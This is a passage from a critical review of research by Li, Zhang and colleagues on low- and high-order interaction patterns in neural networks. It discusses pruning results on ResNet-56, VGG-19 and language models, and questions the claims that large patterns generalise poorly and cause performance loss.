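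The weakest part is the researchers' practical advice that collecting large fine-tuning datasets "may offer limited additional value" because the useful stage is so brief. Each step used 64 examples, so 1,000 steps used 64,000, slightly more than one pass through the roughly 58,000 emotion comments. The stage is brief only compared with the full 30 epochs, during which the model saw the same comments repeatedly. Overfitting to repeated examples is a reason to stop early or to collect more data. To find out whether more data would help, the researchers would need to continue training on new examples.

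### Pruning removes large patterns first

Li and colleagues pruned two trained image classifiers, ResNet-56 and VGG-19, removing parameters in small steps without further training, and compared the patterns before and after. They count a pattern as preserved if it remains salient with the same sign. They call patterns of one to three variables low-order and all others high-order.

| | Parameters removed, ResNet-56 | Parameters removed, VGG-19 | Test accuracy | Low-order strength preserved | High-order strength preserved |
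|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | up to 14.6% | up to 59.8% | stays at about 92.1% | 82% | 30% |
| Phase 2 | up to 39.7% | up to 77.4% | falls to about 10.3% | 10% | 1% |
| Phase 3 | up to 50.2% | up to 99.2% | stays at about 10.0% | 10% | 1% |

With ten categories of picture, an accuracy of 10 per cent is no better than guessing. In phase 1, about 96 per cent of the strength of the removed effects cancelled out, compared with about 75 per cent in phase 2.

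They then removed single blocks of layers, or random parts of the internal features, from six larger image classifiers and four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Retraining models of this size on held-out data was impractical, so here they counted a pattern as generalisable if another, independently trained model shared it. When the removal barely increased the test loss, the networks kept about 70 per cent of their low-order strength and about 90 per cent of their generalisable strength. When it increased the loss substantially, the networks kept about 40 per cent and 65 per cent respectively.

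Li and colleagues call the loss of low-order patterns that don't cancel "the direct cause" of the fall in performance, but this nearly restates the fall. The score is the sum of the patterns' effects, so if the score for the correct answer drops, their sum must have dropped by the same amount. Patterns whose effects cancel can disappear without changing the score of the complete input. The more informative findings are that the cancelling patterns are mostly large and that pruning removes them first.

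Li and colleagues say there is still no rigorous proof of why low-order patterns survive pruning better. Noise offers a partial explanation. If pruning slightly shifts the masked scores, high-order patterns are more likely to change sign or drop below the threshold, whether or not they are useful.

### Would a network be better without its large patterns?

Most of these results are correlations. Large patterns appear late in training, agree less between networks, cancel each other out more, and grow when the loss gap grows. To show that they harm a network, someone would have to remove them and find that the network does better on new data.

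Phase 1 of the pruning study comes fairly close to this. The classifiers lost about 70 per cent of their high-order strength, but their test accuracy hardly changed. If the high-order patterns had been harmful, accuracy should have risen. The result suggests that the original large patterns were not essential for classifying complete pictures. But pruning also creates new large patterns, so the result doesn't show how a network without any would perform.

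In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starting values and penalised patterns that the two networks in a pair didn't share. VGG-16 and AlexNet networks trained this way kept their accuracy at higher levels of pruning than networks trained without the penalty. Changing the patterns during training gives better evidence than a correlation, but the penalty applies to unshared patterns of any size, and the reported benefit is resistance to pruning. The penalty also trains the networks to agree on masked inputs, which might make them more robust for reasons unrelated to the patterns. A direct test would penalise only patterns of four or more variables and compare the test accuracy with that of networks trained with an ordinary penalty on large parameters.

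Some tasks need large patterns. If a contract is valid only with six signatures, a network that checks contracts needs a pattern of six variables, and that pattern will work for every new contract. A network for the odd-or-even task also needs large patterns. Removing these patterns would ruin both networks.

A pattern's order also depends on the choice of variables. If the first name and surname in each signature are separate variables, the same rule becomes a twelve-variable pattern, although the network hasn't changed. "High-order patterns generalise poorly" is therefore at most a rule of thumb for a particular kind of data and choice of variables.

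The studies also add together AND and OR patterns of the same order, although large AND patterns are fragile and large OR patterns have useful redundancy. Reporting the two types separately would show whether large OR patterns generalise as badly as large AND patterns.

The proof and the main experiments come from Zhang's group, so their agreement isn't independent replication. Large patterns were also the least stable in the Tongji University study of prompt formats, but that study didn't track networks through training or test them on held-out data. A useful replication would include chance levels for each order, compare networks trained on the same data, and measure the plain AND effects, which don't depend on the AND-OR search.
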